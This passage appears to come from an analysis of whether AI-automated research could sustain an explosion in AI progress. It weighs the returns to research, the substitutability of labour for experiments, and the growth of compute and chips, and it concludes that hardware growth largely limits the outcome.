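If labour can replace experiments and r is above 1, the explosion could continue even if chips stopped improving. If r is slightly below 1, slow hardware growth still has a large effect. At r = 0.9, for example, each doubling of compute leads to ten doublings of effective compute, so a yearly doubling of compute would be enough to sustain the explosion. The world's AI computing capacity has already been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

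When σ is 1, better chips alone would give growth close to today's at best, and in most cases well below it. With purchases of more chips as well, a thousandfold gain would be possible only if r were near the top of its range and capacity kept doubling every seven months, faster than the nine-month pace of recent chip sales. The sudden arrival of AI labour could cause an initial burst of growth, but it would fade unless compute kept growing quickly.

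In the last row, software hardly contributes in the long run. The largest training runs grow with the supply of compute, so new chips don't increase the number of useful experiments. Hardware therefore has to provide all ten doublings. Developers could avoid this by keeping their largest models the same size and using new chips for experiments, but they would give up the gains from training larger models.
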